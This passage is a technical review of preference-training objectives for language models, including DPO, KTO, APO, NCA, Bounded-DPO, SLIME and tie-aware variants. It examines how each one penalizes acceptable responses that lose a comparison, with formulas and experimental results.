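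Slocum and colleagues tested soft preference learning on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using Anthropic's dialogue data. The usual way to get more variety from a trained model is to raise its temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities, but high temperatures soon produce nonsense. In stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO-trained model kept using the name Amelia, and raising the temperature added both variety and broken text. The model trained with soft preference learning produced different names and families with far fewer errors.

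Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with a higher temperature on all nine combinations of three quality measures and three diversity measures. On six of the nine, it also beat three more careful sampling methods. Quality still declined when diversity was increased far enough.

In mathematics, soft preference learning helped only on hard problems when the model had many attempts. On the hardest grade-school problems, its success rate over 128 attempts was 10% higher than DPO's and 4% higher than DPO's at a raised temperature. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where concentrating on the most likely approach usually works. On multiple-choice questions, soft preference learning also made the model's confidence match its accuracy more closely. These results show that developers can recover useful variety by changing the objective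 while keeping the same comparisons.

### Penalizing answers that are really wrong

Pushing down losers is not enough on its own to destroy diversity. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that training only by pushing responses down helped preserve diversity when those responses were verifiably wrong. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems. One learned only from its correct answers, another only from its incorrect answers, and the third from both, using GRPO.

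The table shows the share of problems that each model solved in one attempt and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts. A high score on 256 attempts suggests that the model still uses different approaches.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Reward correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
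| Penalize wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

Penalizing only wrong answers improved first-attempt accuracy almost as much as GRPO did, without reducing how many problems the model could solve in 256 attempts. After training that rewarded only correct answers, the model could no longer solve some MATH problems it had been able to solve before. The differences on AIME amount to only one to three problems out of 30, but the model's entropy during training fits the same pattern. It stayed near its original level when only wrong answers were penalized and fell sharply when only correct answers were rewarded.

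Zhu and colleagues explain this through the logits. When the model produces token $y$ and receives a reward $R$ of 1 or −1, the logits of that token and of any other token $v$ change in proportion to

$$\Delta z_y \propto R\,\pi_y(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v \propto -R\,\pi_v\,\pi_y$$

Rewarding one token lowers the logits of all the others, including good alternatives, while penalizing one raises the others, especially the likely ones. Treating each condolence note as a single token and taking one step of size 1 shows the effect on an acceptable response that lost its comparison.

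| Update | Long note | Short note | Tactless note |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Reward the long note | 59.4% | 23.9% | 16.7% |
| Penalize the tactless note | 53.1% | 30.6% | 16.4% |
| Penalize the short note | 56.0% | 23.5% | 20.5% |

Penalizing the tactless note slightly raises the probability of both good notes. Penalizing the short note instead takes probability from a good response and gives some of it to the bad one. But rewarding the long note lowers the short note's probability almost as much as a direct penalty does, so exempting acceptable losers from the penalty wouldn't be enough to preserve them if training kept rewarding the same winner. This may be why reinforcement learning reduced diversity on grade-school mathematics by 37 points in the Instruct line of Olmo 3, even though a correct answer doesn't count as a loser there.

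Penalizing only errors has another advantage, according to Zhu and colleagues. Training stops changing the model on a problem once the model no longer gets it wrong. Pairwise training has no such stopping point. The researchers got the best overall balance by keeping the rewards for correct answers but reducing their weight to a tenth. This version solved 76.6% of MATH problems on the first attempt and 96.7% within 256 attempts.

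The experiment suggests that the harm from a penalty depends on whether the losing response is actually bad, but it didn't test what happens when that response is good. It also used a model that was already good at mathematics and trained it on responses it had just generated, whereas DPO usually trains on a fixed set. A direct test would penalize some correct answers at random and check whether the model could still find as many solutions.

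## Training objectives that score each response against a fixed point

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two implicit rewards, so it can't distinguish a good short condolence note from an insult when either one loses. Researchers have proposed many losses that control each response separately. Several compare a response with an *anchor*, a fixed point such as a score threshold or the model's starting probability. Most of their designers mainly wanted to stop the winner from becoming less likely, but a loss can do that while still making every loser less likely.

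### Losses that protect only the winner

The simplest repair adds a supervised term, which rewards the model for making the winner more likely:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Cho and colleagues show that the upward push on the winner then has a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w) + \alpha$, where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the winner and loser. At the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, this weight starts at 1.05, of which DPO contributes only 0.05. As $\hat r_w$ rises further above $\hat r_l$, DPO's part shrinks while the supervised part stays constant, so training increasingly resembles plain imitation of the winners.

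The direct push on the loser is the same as in DPO, but the loser also loses probability indirectly, because the winner's gain has to come from other responses. In Cho and colleagues' 100-pass run on Qwen 0.5B, the supervised term drove the winners' probability toward 100% and the losers' toward zero. Their analysis of the loss suggests that an alpha of 0.1 or less barely changes DPO's behavior, while an alpha of 10 moves the model far from the reference.

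DPO-Positive (DPOP) applies a penalty only when the winner has become less likely than it was at the start:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \lambda \max(0, -\hat r_w)\big)$$

While the winner stays above its starting probability, DPOP is the same as ordinary DPO, and the short note has no protection. If the winner falls below it, the penalty shrinks the margin inside $\sigma$, which raises the weight on both responses and pushes the short note down harder than DPO would. For example, if the winner's implicit reward is −0.5 and the loser's is −1.5, DPO pushes the loser down with a weight of 0.27 times beta, while DPOP with $\lambda = 2$ uses 0.5 times beta, almost twice as much.

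Balanced preference optimization (BPO), from Sun and colleagues, works on whichever response is lagging:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\min(\hat r_w, -\alpha\, \hat r_l)\big)$$

Each step raises only the winner's probability if it hasn't risen enough, and otherwise lowers only the loser's. A smaller alpha makes each downward step smaller, and Sun and colleagues describe it as a lighter penalty on losers. But it also means the loser has to fall further, because the two sides balance at $\hat r_l = -\hat r_w/\alpha$. With alpha at 0.3, a value they used in some experiments, and beta at 0.1, a winner that has become 2.7 times more likely is balanced by a loser that has become 28 times less likely. With alpha at 1, the loser would be only 2.7 times less likely.

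Bounded-DPO, the remedy that Cho and colleagues propose, limits how much the model can gain by suppressing the loser. It replaces the loser's probability in the DPO loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

The probability that the mixture gives the losing response can't drop below $(1-\lambda)$ times that response's starting probability. At the recommended $\lambda$ of 0.5 and a beta of 0.1, reducing the losing response's own probability to zero adds only 0.07 to the margin, while in DPO the possible gain has no limit. Once the short note is ten times less likely than at the start, the objective pushes its probability down about a tenth as hard as DPO does.

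Of the four methods, this one penalizes an acceptable loser the least, but Cho and colleagues prove that for a single pair, its optimum still gives the winner a probability of 100% and the loser zero. Once lowering the loser's probability no longer reduces the loss, the loss can fall further only if the winner's probability rises. That eventually takes probability from every other response, including good notes that no judge compared.

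They tested the methods on Qwen2.5 models, using IFEval and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO came first each time, but by small margins and with one training run per configuration. The scores also don't measure whether the trained model still produces good responses that lost their comparisons.

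The evidence for BPO has the same gap. On five sets of competition-level mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 46.7% with BPO, 44.9% with DPOP and 41.0% with DPO. About three-quarters of BPO's lead over DPOP comes from solving two more of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. The training pairs also contained few acceptable losers, because Sun and colleagues ranked responses by whether the final answer was correct and dropped any prompt whose responses all got the same reward. A loss that suppresses wrong answers efficiently should do well on such data, so these results don't show how BPO would perform on tasks like writing condolence notes, where the losing response may still be acceptable.

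### KTO and the labels it needs

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh and colleagues, doesn't need pairs. Each response has its own label, desirable or undesirable, and training maximizes a value that depends on the label:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases} \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

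The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ both default to 1. The anchor $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, which the method estimates roughly by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch. The anchor therefore tracks how far the model has moved in general, and information about quality comes only from the labels.

If someone labels both condolence notes desirable, KTO trains the model toward both. That is the right treatment for an acceptable response that lost its comparison, and DPO can't express it. But the public datasets that Ethayarajh and colleagues used contain comparisons, so they labeled every winner desirable and every loser undesirable, which gives the short note the same label as an insult. They call this "a naive assumption", made for simplicity, and expect that a more careful conversion would work better. For data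 with numerical ratings, they suggest using a threshold instead. If the threshold were 7, notes rated 9 and 8 would both be labeled desirable.

KTO pushes down an undesirable response most strongly when $r$ is near $z_0$, and the push weakens as $r$ moves away in either direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against bad labels, because training largely ignores examples that are very hard to fit. An acceptable response that lost its comparison gets little protection unless the model had already made it much more likely. Otherwise, the push fades only after the response has become much less likely.

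Collecting more judgments doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose a response wins a fraction $p$ of many comparisons, and each win counts as a desirable label and each loss as an undesirable one. With $z_0$ held fixed, the net upward push is proportional to

$$p\,\lambda_D - (1-p)\,\lambda_U$$

The direction of the push never changes during training, so with equal weights, the probability of a short note that wins 45% of the time falls without limit. DPO with a beta of 0.1 would have left it 12% of the probability shared by the two notes. Ethayarajh and colleagues present siding with the majority mostly as an advantage when judges contradict each other, but they acknowledge that it conflicts with many theories of fairness and could make models' outputs more uniform.

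Adjusting the weights can partly solve this problem. Training pushes a response up whenever $p$ exceeds $\lambda_U/(\lambda_D + \lambda_U)$. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. At a ratio of 1.33, the threshold is 43%, and the short note rises along with the long one. The weights therefore set a crude standard of acceptability, based on how often a response wins. This requires several judgments of the same response, because a response that lost its only comparison has a win rate of 0%, which is below the threshold whatever the weights.

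Average performance doesn't seem to suffer from the naive labels. On UltraFeedback, a version of Mistral-7B trained with KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K, compared with 40.0% for DPO. It still scored 50.0% when Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one response from each pair, which halved the data. So a model can learn from a losing response without also being trained on the one that beat it.

### APO and the quality of the model itself

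*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where training should perhaps make even the winner less likely. If a model usually writes responses worth 9 out of 10, and the dataset contains pairs with a winner worth 8 and a loser worth 6, making the winner more likely could make the model worse. The case is realistic, since models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the winners in UltraFeedback.

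Anchored preference optimization (APO) is a family of losses that fix the direction in which each response should move. The paper develops two of them:

$$L_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_w) + \sigma(\hat r_l), \qquad L_{\text{down}} = \sigma(\hat r_w) - \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

With $\delta(t) = \sigma(t)(1-\sigma(t))$, which peaks at a quarter when $t = 0$, a training step moves the parameters in these directions:

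$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{zero}} = \beta\big[\delta(\hat r_w)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w) - \delta(\hat r_l)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{down}} = \beta\big[-\delta(\hat r_w)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w) + \delta(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the winning response and lowers the probability of the losing one. APO-down lowers both, and lowers the loser's more. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero when the winners are better than what the model writes, and APO-down when they are worse.

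APO-zero and APO-down both make every losing response less likely. A weak model that usually writes notes worth 5 would benefit from training that makes both a 9 and an 8 more likely, but APO-zero still makes the 8 less likely. The paper's general definition allows a variant that raises the probability of both responses, though the paper doesn't develop one. It suggests, as future work, using a reward model to choose a variant for each pair. If the choice is only between APO-zero and APO-down, this would protect some models from bad winners, but acceptable losers would still be penalized.

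APO-down goes further and penalizes acceptable winners. For example, it lowers the probability of a winning response worth 8 out of 10 because the model being trained can usually do better. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say explicitly that desirability depends on the model. That makes sense if the goal is the highest average score, but a developer who wants to keep several kinds of good response available would need a different anchor.

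### NCA and numerical scores

Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) comes closest to using absolute quality. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, designed it for data in which each of $K$ responses to a prompt has a numerical score $s_i$. The method turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\alpha}}, \qquad L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[w_i \log\sigma(\hat r_i) + \frac{1}{K}\log\sigma(-\hat r_i)\Big]$$

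This weighting is a *softmax*, and the temperature $\alpha$ controls how much a difference in score matters. The $w_i$ term in the loss pushes a response up, and the $1/K$ term pushes it down. When training begins, every implicit reward is zero and the net push is proportional to $w_i - 1/K$. If two notes have the same score, each has a weight of one half, so the pushes cancel and neither note moves. A loss trained on a forced choice between the two notes could not produce this result from a single label.

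The derivative also shows where each response settles. It is zero when $w_i\,\sigma(-\hat r_i) = \sigma(\hat r_i)/K$, and since $\sigma(t)/\sigma(-t) = e^t$, that means

$$\hat r_i = \log(K w_i) = \frac{s_i}{\alpha} - \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_j e^{s_j/\alpha}\Big)$$

If the long note scores 9 and the short one scores 8, their weights at a temperature of 1 are 0.731 and 0.269. Doubling the weights and taking logarithms gives target implicit rewards of 0.38 for the long note and −0.62 for the short one. The short note's target is therefore finite, but at a beta of 0.1 it corresponds to about 1/490 of the note's starting probability.

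| Scores | Higher-scoring response settles at | Lower-scoring response settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| 8 and 3 | 0.69 | −4.31 |
| 9 and 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

NCA separates narrow defeats from decisive ones, which improves on a bare label. But its anchor is an average over the responses to the same prompt, not a standard of acceptability. Training makes a response scored 8 less likely when it is paired with a 9 and more likely when it is paired with a 3. If two responses have equal scores, their likelihoods don't change, whether both are terrible or both are excellent. This follows from the method's goal, because with enough responses per prompt, NCA's optimum has the same form as in reinforcement learning, which also judges a response against what the model already tends to write.

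A higher temperature weakens the effect. At a temperature of 10, the short note settles at −0.05 instead of −0.62. As the temperature approaches zero, the winner's weight approaches one and the scores stop mattering. This limit is also the version used for data with only pairwise labels. In it, the winner settles at $\log 2$, and the objective keeps pushing the loser down indefinitely.

The next table compares how strongly each objective lowers the probability of a response whose only label is that it lost a comparison. It gives the downward weight on the losing response's log-probability as a multiple of beta, with beta set to 0.1 and the winning response at its starting probability. For KTO, the anchor $z_0$ is zero, and for Bounded-DPO, $\lambda$ is 0.5.

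| Loser's probability | DPO | KTO and APO-zero | NCA on pairs | Bounded-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 times rarer | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| A million times rarer | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 | Almost 0 |
| 10<sup>20</sup> times rarer | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | Almost 0 |

Developers can offset differences between columns by adjusting the learning rate, so the important comparison is within each column, from top to bottom. KTO, APO-zero and NCA keep pushing down the probability of a losing response for about as long as DPO does, and only Bounded-DPO stops early.

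Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the scores helped more than the anchor. They trained a version of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's scores for four responses to each prompt. They compared NCA with InfoNCA, which uses the same scores but, like DPO, controls only relative probabilities. On MT-Bench, InfoNCA scored 7.63, NCA 7.52 and DPO 7.34. People preferred NCA's answers to DPO's 59% of the time, and InfoNCA's answers to DPO's 57% of the time.

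NCA's clearest advantage came when it was trained on pairs of solutions to reasoning problems, without scores. The larger model, Mixtral-8×7B, averaged 56.3% on eight tests before this training, 50.1% after DPO and 57.9% after NCA. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to NCA keeping the winner's probability from falling, since the winner in these data is often the correct answer. They expect DPO to remain suitable for summaries and role-play, which have no single right answer.

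### Comparisons on language models

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues ran the most complete early comparison. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table shows the average change from the starting score of 41.45% across the 18 copies of the model they saved during each run.

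| Source of the pairs | DPO | Paired KTO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers, ranked by a judge | −0.74 | −2.89 | −1.99 | +0.64 |
| The model's own answers, ranked by a judge | +0.56 | −0.51 | +0.02 | +1.60 |
| A stronger model's revision over the model's own answer | −1.68 | +0.79 | +2.93 | −5.22 |
| A stronger model's separate answer over the model's own answer | −6.94 | −5.21 | −2.72 | −12.51 |

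The best single result was a gain of 7.65 points for APO-zero on the revised answers, against 0.55 for DPO on the same pairs. These figures come from the best of 18 copies, picked by their test scores, so they overstate both methods' gains, and the averages are more reliable. The averages support the advice to use APO-down when the winners are worse than the model and APO-zero when they are much better, but not the paper's claim that APO-zero is also best for the model's own answers. On those, APO-down averaged higher on both versions of the test.

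The last two rows are more informative about acceptable losers than the differences between columns. In both datasets, the model itself wrote the losers and a stronger model wrote the winners. APO-zero pushed down the same kind of loser in both, and probabilities changed similarly during training, yet it helped with one dataset and hurt with the other. In one dataset, the winners were revisions that kept most of the loser's text, so the two differed mostly in the improvements. In the other, the winners were written separately and differed from the losers in many ways unrelated to quality. At least in this experiment, what the winner had that the loser lacked mattered more than whether the loser deserved a penalty.

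On a much smaller model, APO's advantage over DPO disappeared. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (Yao, Yuan and Chen, 2025) reports AlpacaEval win rates for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The model scored 32.9% before training, 34.0% after APO-zero and 34.4% after DPO. The paper's own variant, which scored 36.0%, replaces the curve $\sigma$ in APO-zero with a straight line that ends at a margin, so training eventually stops lowering a loser's probability. At the paper's settings, it stops only after the loser has become at least 22,000 times less likely, and most examples never reached that point.

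*SLIME* (February 2026) is unusual in protecting the loser on purpose. Its loss has three parts. One is a supervised term for the winner. Another widens the gap between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token and switches off completely when the gap reaches 1.5. The third part raises the loser's tokens when they become too improbable:

$$L_l = \lambda_l\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in y_l}\Big[\mathrm{softplus}\big(-\log \pi_\theta(t) - \delta\big)^{p}\Big], \qquad \mathrm{softplus}(u) = \log(1 + e^u)$$

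With $\delta$ at 1.25, this term is weak for tokens with a probability well above 29% and grows quickly below that. This puts a floor under the losing response's probability, which DPO doesn't do. The floor is soft and low, since a log-probability gap of 1.5 per token still makes a 200-token loser 10<sup>130</sup> times less likely than a winner of the same length. It is also the same for a kind note and an insult, because the loss doesn't depend on how good the losing response was.

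| Model | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, SLIME | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.92 | 5.49 | 11.1 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.30 | 5.93 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.15 | 6.15 | 11.8 | 13.1 |

SLIME did better on MT-Bench with all three models. On Arena-Hard, where each score has an uncertainty of one to two points, the two methods were about even. Removing the floor from the Gemma run lowered its MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.74, but keeping the floor and changing the exponent $p$ lowered the score about as much, to between 5.66 and 5.86 for every other value tested. The result is therefore only weak evidence that protecting losing responses helps. Removing the supervised term for the winner lowered the score more, to 5.21. The paper gives preserving diversity as one reason for the floor but doesn't measure diversity.

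### A speech model with good losers

None of these comparisons shows how many of the losers were acceptable, but an experiment on synthetic speech comes closer. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, trained CosyVoice, a model that reads text aloud in a given voice, on pairs in which a human recording always beat the model's own speech. They measured intelligibility by the word error rate, the share of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong. Before training, CosyVoice's rate was 3.87%, slightly worse than the human recordings' 3.40%, but its speech scored higher than the recordings on predicted quality and on similarity to the target speaker. Most of the losers were probably acceptable, and some may have been better than the winners.

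The next table shows the word error rate after training and the average change in log-probability per token for two fixed sets of speech, the human recordings and the model's original output.

| Method and beta | Word error rate | Change for human recordings | Change for the model's original speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 0.1 | 4.59% | −0.348 | −1.448 |
| APO-zero, 0.1 | 3.73% | +0.083 | −0.516 |
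| NCA, 0.1 | 3.76% | +0.033 | −0.420 |
| DPO, 0.01 | 29.78% | −3.473 | −22.301 |
| APO-zero, 0.01 | 3.77% | +0.056 | −9.243 |
| NCA, 0.01 | 3.67% | +0.061 | −7.078 |

At a beta of 0.1, these three methods and a reweighted version of DPO all lowered the probability of at least 99.9% of the model's original outputs. As the formulas imply, the anchored losses changed how the probabilities of winning responses moved, but the probabilities of losing responses still fell.

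But penalizing those losers didn't reliably damage the speech. With APO-zero at a beta of 0.01, the average token of the original speech became about 10,000 times less likely, yet the model was as intelligible as before. Reweighted DPO suppressed the original speech slightly less, but the model's error rate rose to 25.57%. The speech likely stayed intelligible under APO-zero because many token sequences encode nearly the same sound, so the model could stop producing one exact sequence and still speak in much the same way. Text also allows close paraphrases, though probably fewer.

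In this setting, the same methods kept the human recordings likely and the speech intelligible, but that pattern didn't hold elsewhere. When Vu and colleagues used speech from a stronger synthesizer as the winners, DPO made those winners less likely but still cut the word error rate from 3.87% to 3.27%. With human recordings and a different model, GPT-SoVITS, APO-zero made the winners more likely, but the error rate rose from 9.50% to 11.78%. Measuring changes in probability therefore can't replace listening to the output. The study didn't measure variety, so it can't show whether the model lost acceptable ways of reading a sentence.

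### Use in a released model

At least one widely available model was trained with an anchored loss. *SmolLM3 3B*, Hugging Face's page for its small open model, lists APO as the alignment step after supervised fine-tuning. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), notes on the developers' account of the project, identifies the variant as APO-zero and reports gains of 15 to 20 points over the fine-tuned model on instruction-following tests such as IFEval.

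That comparison shows that preference training helped SmolLM3 a great deal, but not how much the anchor contributed, because the baseline had no preference training. Weights & Biases' *HuggingFace's new LLM SmolLM3* describes APO as a more stable alternative to DPO, but stability is a different benefit from not penalizing acceptable responses that lost a comparison.

The choice of data probably limited how often acceptable responses were penalized. According to BestHub's *Smol Training Playbook*, a summary of the same account, the developers took winners from a strong model, such as Qwen3-32B, and losers from a much weaker one, such as Qwen3-0.6B. A model with 0.6 billion parameters writes many bad answers, and APO-zero should make those less likely. But it also penalized the small model's good answers, because the loss function doesn't distinguish good losing answers from bad ones. The larger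 model's answers also tend to be longer, so penalizing a brief answer from the small model would also have pushed the model being trained toward longer answers.

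## Absolute quality labels in data and reward models

A loss function can't treat a good losing answer differently from a bad one if the data don't record the difference. Developers can record it when they collect judgments, by letting judges do more than pick a winner, or add it later by checking each response against a standard.

### Letting judges declare a tie

The smallest change is to keep the pairs that judges consider equally good. Developers usually discard them, as the teams behind Llama 3 and Qwen 2 did, and the Bradley-Terry model has no place for them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, rebuilt DPO on two older models of comparison that do. Let $d$ be the first response's implicit reward minus the second's. In the Rao-Kupper model, a response wins outright only if it is ahead by enough:

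$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+\nu e^{-d}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (\nu^2-1)\,P(y_1 \succ y_2)\,P(y_2 \succ y_1)$$

The setting $\nu$ is greater than 1, and larger values make ties more common. At 3, the value in the experiments, two equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. The Davidson model instead leaves the odds of a win against a loss as they are in the Bradley-Terry model and adds a tie as a third outcome, with a setting $\kappa$ for how common ties are:

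$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\kappa}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\kappa}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\kappa}$$

Under both models, a tie is most likely when $d$ is zero. If a judge calls the two condolence notes equal, training therefore pulls them back toward the odds they started with. But a pair with a declared winner still has no finite optimum. Under the Rao-Kupper model, the first push on such a pair is stronger than in DPO, at 0.75 times beta instead of 0.5 times beta. The tie option therefore helps an acceptable response only if the judge uses it.

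Chen and colleagues tested the idea on translation and summarization. They sampled eight responses to each prompt and treated the two with the closest scores as a tie. Adding these ties to ordinary DPO training, which had to treat one response as the winner, made the model worse at its task. The tie-aware versions performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference model.

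They also measured the gaps in implicit reward on Chinese-to-English translations that the models hadn't trained on. The table shows the results at a beta of 0.1. The last column converts the standard deviation of the gap between two tied translations into a change in their relative odds.

| Training | Average gap, clear pairs | Typical gap, tied pairs | Change in odds, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
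| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 | 10<sup>57</sup> times |
| DPO, ties included | 2.4 | 4.8 | 10<sup>21</sup> times |
| Rao-Kupper, ties included | 2.9 | 1.3 | 440,000 times |
| Davidson, ties included | 4.6 | 2.0 | 490 million times |

The first row describes the usual practice of discarding ties. That model strongly favored one of two nearly equal translations almost every time, even though it was trained on no tied pairs. Leaving ties out therefore doesn't protect acceptable alternatives, because the model applies what it learned from clear pairs to close ones. Including ties reduces the problem a great deal, but a 440,000-fold shift is still large, and making it small takes a larger beta. At a beta of 1, the typical shift was about 5-fold with the Rao-Kupper model and 2,700-fold with DPO on clear pairs.

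Two responses can have the closest scores and still both be bad. A further experiment on grade-school mathematics came closer to ensuring that tied responses were good, because it drew its ties from problems on which all eight of the model's solutions were correct. In slides on the work, Chen reports better accuracy than DPO and attributes it to the model keeping more of the answers it already got right. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces another tie-aware version of DPO and also reports better results than standard DPO on Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B.

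A tie label still doesn't show whether the responses are good or bad. A pair of kind notes and a pair of insults can both be labeled ties, and the loss is equally low whether both responses in a pair become a thousand times more likely or a thousand times less likely. To distinguish good pairs from bad ones, the judge needs a way to mark that neither response is good enough.

### Letting judges reject every response

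Judges for HelpSteer2-Preference could mark that neither response was valid, but according to Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, the dataset's builders used that label only to remove bad examples. Rho and Lee train on it instead. Their judge can choose any of the $J$ responses or an *outside option*, which means rejecting them all. They set the score of rejection to zero, so the chance of choosing response $i$ is

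$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R_j}}$$

The 1 in the denominator is $e^0$, the term for rejection. It fixes the constant that ordinary comparisons leave undetermined. Two hypothetical pairs of condolence notes illustrate this.

| Scores | Judge picks the long note | Judge picks the short note | Judge rejects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.0 | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| −1.0 and −1.5 | 23% | 14% | 63% |

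In both rows, 62% of the judges who pick a note prefer the long one, so the rows can be distinguished by their rejections but not by ordinary comparisons. Rho and Lee define a note as acceptable if its score is positive, which means a judge who saw it alone would accept it more often than not. The standard varies by prompt, since people tolerate more errors in a creative answer than in a factual one.

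When the judge picks the long note, the dataset records that it beat both rejection and the short note, but not whether the short note would also have beaten rejection. The training step lowers the short note's score even if that note is acceptable, with a weight equal to its predicted chance of being chosen. When all scores start at zero, that weight is a third, compared with a half under the Bradley-Terry model, so the score still falls, but by less. To learn that short notes are acceptable, the reward model needs other comparisons in which similar notes win. Asking the judge to accept or reject each note separately would show directly whether the short note is acceptable.

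The formula also assumes that adding a response takes the same proportion of choices from every other option. A judge who sees a single note with a score of −1.0 rejects it 73% of the time. If the judge sees two identical copies, the formula predicts that they will reject both only 58% of the time, although the second copy is no better than the first. Rho and Lee acknowledge the assumption and consider it tolerable.

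In their experiment, Gemma-3-270M, a very small model, continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 to 1, where any positive score counted as acceptable. They simulated human judgments by adding random noise to these scores. The noise was large enough that the simulated human would reject even a continuation with a perfect score 27% of the time.

They used the resulting reward model for *best-of-N sampling*, in which the language model writes N responses and the system shows the highest-scoring one. This raises average quality, but the highest of many noisy scores is often an overestimate. If 90% of a model's responses to a hard prompt score below zero, the best of 32 will score below zero only 3% of the time, so the system will almost always approve one. As N grew from 1 to 32, the number of unacceptable responses the system approved rose from 104 to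 210.

Rho and Lee therefore generated the 32 responses in two batches of 16 and stopped after the first if its best response passed a threshold. They tried a threshold of zero and a stricter one that rises with the number of responses.

| Method | Unacceptable, approved | Acceptable, turned away | Share of acceptable responses approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 | 210 | 74 | 95.4% |
| Two batches, threshold of zero | 225 | 73 | 95.4% |
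| Two batches, stricter threshold | 63 | 548 | 65.7% |

The stricter threshold cut wrongful approvals by 70%, but it rejected seven times as many acceptable responses. It may suit a medical chatbot that can pass the question to a person, but it would be a poor rule for deciding which responses to penalize in training. The threshold of zero mainly saved time, reducing the average from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds.

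These tests measured selection, not training. When the simulated judge chose a response, Rho and Lee counted it as acceptable and left the loser out of the evaluation. The results therefore don't show how the reward model scores acceptable responses that lost, which are the ones that matter most here.

### Requiring the loser to have a flaw

Fixing the zero point of a reward model doesn't by itself change what reinforcement learning does with the scores. The ideal model depends only on differences between scores, so at a beta of 0.1 it favors a note that scores 1.5 over one that scores 1.0 by 148 to 1, and it favors −1.0 over −1.5 by the same ratio. The developer has to use the absolute information somewhere else, such as when choosing which pairs to train on.

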